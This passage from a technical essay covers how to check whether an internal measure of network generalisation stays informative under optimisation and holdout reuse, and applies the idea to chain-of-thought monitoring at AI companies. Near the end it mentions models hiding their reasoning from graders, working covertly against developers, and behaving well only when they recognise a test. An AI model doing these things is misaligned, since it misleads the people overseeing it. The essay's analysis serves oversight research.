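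The team should try at least two ways of improving the measure's value, because the effect on accuracy can depend on the method, as it did for sharpness in Kaur and colleagues' experiments. It should also record other quantities, such as the weight norm, which explained why Howe's runs stalled.

### A rising series of pressures

Optimising a measure can help at one strength and do harm at a higher one, as Gao and colleagues found with reward models. The fourth check is therefore to repeat the training at several strengths, for example $\lambda$ = 0, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, with about ten seeds for each, and plot both the measure and the true test accuracy against $\lambda$. If going from 0.1 to 1 improves the measure but lowers accuracy from 87% to 85%, the team should use 0.1. The series has to include values above the planned strength, because otherwise the team can't see how close that strength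 is to the point where accuracy falls.

When the measure is used only to select among finished runs, this check needs one large pool of networks. The team can take 100 networks with known test accuracy, draw many random groups of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, pick the network with the best value of the measure in each group, and average the test accuracy of the chosen networks for each group size.

Rare failures are the easiest to miss. If one run in a hundred collapses despite an excellent reading, there is about a two-in-three chance that a pool of 40 runs contains no such case. A team would need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

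In a hypothetical example, a team trains 40 networks normally and finds a correlation of 0.8 between its measure and test accuracy, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 0.89. It then trains another 40 with the measure included in the loss and finds a correlation of 0.2, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.48.

The drop in correlation from 0.8 to 0.2 is too large to put down to chance (p ≈ 0.0001). If the measure and test accuracy are both roughly normal, choosing the best of 40 networks by the measure gains about 1.7 standard deviations of test accuracy over a random choice when the correlation is 0.8. When it is 0.2, the gain is about 0.4, and the interval includes zero. The team should use labelled test data instead of the measure to judge or choose networks trained on the measure. It can still use the measure on ordinary runs, where the correlation is 0.8.

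The team should decide separately whether to keep the loss term, based on average accuracy on fresh data. If the second group averages 85% and the first 80%, the term is useful even though the measure is no longer informative. If the second group averages 78%, the team should drop the term.

The correlation may also have fallen because the loss term pushed all 40 networks to nearly the same value of the measure, leaving little variation to correlate with accuracy. If the spread of the measure shrank to about 15% of its original size and nothing else changed, the correlation would fall from 0.8 to 0.2. The team can check this by comparing the two groups on the spread of the measure and on the slope of accuracy against it. The measure would be useless for ranking the second group either way, but an unchanged slope would suggest that it was still related to accuracy in the same way.

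### Using the same test set again

All these checks compare the measure with accuracy on labelled data. Each time a team changes its plans because of a test result, its next choice depends partly on chance features of that test set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated how misleading this can be.

Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label of +1 or −1. No classifier can do better than 50% on new data of this kind. Their procedure kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, beyond a minimum strength. It then took the 500 with the strongest correlation in the training set and predicted the label by a vote among them. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on both the training set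 and the holdout set. The holdout score was wrong because the procedure had also used the holdout set to choose the attributes. Dwork and colleagues say that cross-validation would not have solved the problem.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, is a program that answers questions about a holdout set without letting the team see it. Each question asks for the average of some quantity that lies between 0 and 1 for every example. Accuracy qualifies, since each answer counts as 0 or 1. The program works as follows:

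1. The team chooses a threshold *T*, say 4 percentage points, and a budget *B*, say ten corrections.
2. For each question, the program computes the average on the training set and on the holdout set. It compares the difference with *T* plus some random noise.
3. If the difference is below that level, the program returns the training average, so the team learns only that the two averages are close.
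4. If the difference is above it, the program returns the holdout average with a little random noise, reduces *B* by one and draws new noise for the threshold.
5. When *B* reaches zero, the program stops answering.

For a network with 91% accuracy on the training set and 90% on the holdout set, the reported accuracy would normally be 91%. For one with 97% and 88%, it might be 88.4%, which is the holdout accuracy plus noise, and nine corrections would be left. The noise hides the influence of any single holdout example, so the team can't easily tailor its next network to particular examples.

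When Dwork and colleagues repeated the experiment with Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was correct to within the threshold. On a second dataset, where 20 attributes did carry information about the label, the procedure still found a good classifier.

The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of corrections grows more slowly than the square of that size. But to answer 1,000 questions to within 5 points at 95% confidence, with ten corrections, the theorem requires a holdout set of about 69 million examples. If the team fixed the same 1,000 questions in advance, a standard bound would require only about 2,100. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiments than the proof needs, and say that the proof's values are not meant to be applied directly.

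A later paper, *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019), gives another bound on Thresholdout's error. This bound is always at least $T/\sqrt{\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the accepted chance of failure. With $T$ at 4 points and $\beta$ at 5%, the bound is at least about 18 points, which is too wide for most comparisons between networks.

Networks that fit their training data perfectly have a training accuracy of 100%, so nearly every question about them would use up a correction. But Dwork and colleagues note that the first estimate does not have to come from the training set. A team could instead submit the accuracy that its internal measure predicts and check it against the holdout set. Each correction would then usually mark a case where the measure was wrong, so a measure that predicts well could go through a long series of tests with few corrections.

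Thresholdout cannot answer questions about effective dimensionality because it is not an average over separate examples. A companion method, SparseValidate, answers any yes-or-no question about the holdout set and limits the number of failed validations. With 10,000 holdout examples and a tolerance of 5 points, Dwork and colleagues' condition would allow three failures in 1,000 questions about whether training and holdout accuracy agree. This is more practical, but the team does not learn the correct value after a failure.

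### When a second measure helps

A team with few labels may hold back a second internal measure instead, and compute it only on the network it has finally chosen. How much this adds depends on the errors of the two measures. Let both follow the simple model from the best-of-100 example:

$$M_1 = G + \xi_1, \qquad M_2 = G + \xi_2,$$

where all the terms on the right have a standard deviation of 1 and *r* is the correlation between the two errors. The winner by $M_1$ has an expected reading of 3.55 and an expected *G* of 1.77. Its expected reading on the second measure is $1.77\,(1+r)$.

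| Correlation between errors | Expected second reading | True expected *G* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | 2.66 | 1.77 |
| 0.9 | 3.37 | 1.77 |

A second measure shows the full overstatement in the first when their errors are unrelated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the second measure is inflated almost as much as the first, and a team could easily mistake this agreement for confirmation.

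Two measures can look different and still share nearly all their errors. Effective rank and normalised spectral entropy are the same quantity on different scales when computed from the same matrix. Weight norm and path norm both depend on the size of the weights, which the learning rate affects. A more promising pair would be one measure based on weights and another based on activations from new inputs.

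A team can estimate how far two measures share errors by taking a set of networks with known test accuracy, fitting each measure to that accuracy, and correlating the residuals. The set has to include networks trained to optimise one of the measures, because optimisation can create shared errors that ordinary training runs don't have. For example, a loss term that enlarges the logits would raise both average confidence and the margin on training examples.

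The second measure also stays independent only as long as nobody acts on it. If a team keeps training new networks until the two measures agree, it is selecting on both. For the same reason, a refitted probe is a weaker safeguard than a held-out measure if training then uses the probe.

Accuracy on fresh labelled inputs is usually the best second measure. Its error comes mainly from which examples were sampled, so it has little in common with errors caused by the size of the weights or the shape of the loss surface.

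### Keeping a signal out of training at AI companies

AI developers already try to protect a model's chain of thought in this way. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It is text rather than an internal measure, but developers read it for evidence that the final answer may not contain. If a reward depends on the chain of thought, training may favour reasoning that looks good to the grader over reasoning that reveals what the model is doing.

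On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that, under the accompanying guidelines, automated graders that score a model during such training should not be able to see its chain of thought. OpenAI describes the guidelines as initial and expects to revise them.

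A signal can still get into training by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders could read the chain of thought in some training runs for recent OpenAI models, and that Anthropic had made the same mistake. Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. Before treating any signal as held out, a developer therefore needs a policy on what graders should read and a record of what every grader could read.

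Selection for a measure is harder to rule out than direct reward for it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reported that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. Monitorability is how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. These evaluations can catch a decline early. But if the company responds to a poor score by changing the training and trying again, it is selecting for a good score, even when no reward includes that score. A final evaluation that has not influenced any earlier decision would avoid this.

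Outside evaluators could provide an independent measure. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) describes agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will get access to training checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions to assess, among other claims, whether training gave models an incentive to work covertly against their developers. Goodfire will analyse the models' internals. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Even with good access, a measure stops being independent once OpenAI retrains a model to fix what an evaluator found, because the same test is no longer held out for the new version.

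### What the checks cost

A modest version of the first four checks takes about 100 training runs. Five good networks, five with random labels and five with a bad start make 15. Two alternative training settings with five seeds each add 10, the two pushes and the placebo add 30, and five levels of pressure with ten seeds each add 50. These runs take little compute for a small network on modular addition, but too much for a large language model. A team would have to run the checks on a smaller model and hope that the results carry over. Kazanskii's penalty did not carry over even between transformers of different widths.

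Every check except the exact rescalings requires knowing how well the networks actually generalise, which takes labelled data. The team saves labelling only if it can later use the measure on many further runs without labelling more data.

Testing directly often takes less work than it seems. A random sample of 1,000 labelled examples estimates an error rate of 10% to within about 2 percentage points. If the examples are scans that take a radiologist five minutes each, labelling them takes about 83 hours. Comparing two networks takes far less time, because scans on which they agree don't affect the difference in their accuracy. If they disagree on 5% of 2,000 unlabelled scans, the radiologist only has to read those 100, which takes a little over eight hours. This estimates the difference in accuracy to within about one percentage point. A team with only a few candidates should usually label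 the disagreements and leave the internal measure out of the decision.

The balance changes when labelled examples aren't enough to evaluate a model. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test may score well on any number of them. The team can then validate an internal measure on models with a known hidden behaviour, such as password-locked models, although a behaviour that arose naturally may look different inside the network. A progress measure is easier to verify, since the team can record the measure's prediction, continue training, and see whether the skill appears in the outputs.
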